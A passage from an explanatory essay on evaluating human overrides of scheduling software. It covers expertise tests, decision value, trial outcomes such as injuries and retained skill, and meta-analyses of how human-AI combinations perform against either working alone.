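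They then prove that ordinary records of actions and results can't establish all three. Suppose an attendant moves a room to the end of her list and it goes quickly. Her timing may have helped, or she may have known that the room would be quick no matter when she cleaned it. The records can be identical in both cases. Schechtman and colleagues found five kinds of advice that passed a weaker statistical test, and the advisors' notes mentioned money troubles and family circumstances that weren't in the software. That makes expertise plausible, but a hotel that wants proof would still need to randomize.

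Other extensions address how to use human knowledge once a test has detected it. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use human judgment to separate cases that look the same to the algorithm. They find that this judgment can improve predictions on particular cases even when the algorithm does better on average. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues for comparing against the best algorithm an organization could realistically run, which may be much simpler than the best one in a research laboratory.

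What a worker knows may be worthless to a scheduler if it doesn't change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure the value of a person's information as the loss from keeping the software's choice after hearing it. Suppose an understaffed shift costs five times as much as an unnecessary nurse. The hospital should then call in a nurse whenever the risk of running short is above 1 in 6. If the software puts the risk at 60 percent and the charge nurse's information lowers it to 40, the forecast is better but the decision stays the same, so her information saves nothing. If it lowers the risk to 10 percent, calling in a nurse would cost 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average and not calling 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so her information saves 0.4 times the cost of an unnecessary nurse.

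Shah and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with five radiologists, using the cases where a radiologist disagreed most strongly with the software. When both kinds of error counted as equally bad, the radiologist's view had no estimated effect on the best decision in 11 percent of these cases. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed finding, that rose to 97 percent, although the radiologists knew just as much. A hotel that passes the expertise test should therefore also check how often the attendant's knowledge would change the order of the rooms.

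### What to measure

An override that saves time can still hurt somebody, so a trial needs several outcomes:

| Outcome | What to record | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes for the whole job, including walking and entering the override | Workers may tap "finished" long after finishing |
| Errors | Repacked boxes, missed rooms, wrong deliveries | Inspectors may look harder at overridden work if they know which it is |
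| Injuries | Injury reports, pain surveys, distance spent pushing carts | Workers may not report injuries if they fear punishment |
| Service or patient results | Late rooms, waiting times, falls, infections | Averages can hide a neighborhood or group that does badly |
| Work shifted to colleagues | Total time and workload of everyone affected | Individual records credit the person who overrides |
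| Retained skill | Performance on occasional shifts without the scheduler | Workers may be slow at first just because the routine is unfamiliar |

Injuries are particularly hard to study because they are rare. At a rate of five injuries per 100 workers a year, two groups of 500 workers would each have about 25. If overrides prevented a fifth of them, the group with overrides would have about 20, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. A company could get an earlier indication by measuring the time workers spend pushing heavy carts, though less pushing won't necessarily mean fewer injuries.

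Retained skill takes even longer to measure. An attendant who has followed a screen for a year may no longer notice that the guests on one corridor leave early. A hotel chain could introduce the scheduler at its hotels in random order, then compare how well attendants at the early and late hotels plan a few mornings unaided. Liu and colleagues' review of scheduling systems that use machine learning found no common basis for judging long-run performance in the field, so published results are unlikely to give companies much guidance.

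The company should choose its main outcome before the trial, because with six outcomes and several kinds of override, something will usually look better by chance. It should also decide in advance which direction counts as an improvement, as the CONCERN trial's intensive-care transfers showed.

### Comparing with the better of the two alone

Many evaluations only compare how people do with software and without it. A scheduler with overrides should also do better than the scheduler alone. If it does worse, the overrides are harming the measured result. Suppose rooms are late by a total of 50 minutes a shift when attendants choose the order, 40 when they follow the scheduler exactly, and 43 when they can override it. Using the scheduler with overrides reduces lateness by 7 minutes compared with letting attendants choose the order, but adds 3 minutes compared with following the scheduler exactly.

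*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the person was the stronger of the two, the combination outperformed both on average, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

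Two tasks from the same research team illustrate this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

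Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect newer studies of generative AI and found much the same thing. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that could be compared with the AI working alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is encouraging for schedulers that defer only on some kinds of decision. But the analysis doesn't show whether dividing the work caused the improvement, and few of these tasks resemble running a hotel floor or a warehouse.

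Laboratory studies may also understate what people can contribute, because most give them little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session with 30 tasks and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten gave such feedback in at least some conditions. When the AI explained its advice and people got feedback, the two together performed 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, though the estimate is uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they performed 0.31 worse. None of the studies randomized feedback, so something else about them could account for the difference.

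Software can also help by reporting its uncertainty accurately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared several AI advisers that were each correct 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence tracked their correctness. When it tracked well, people working with the AI gained more over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. For the same reason, workers might make better overrides if a scheduler marked which parts of its plan rest on old or missing data.

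A trial that blocks overrides at random can also supply the missing feedback. After a few months, the hotel could tell an attendant that her changes for sleeping guests saved 12 minutes each on average, while her changes to avoid the elevator saved nothing.
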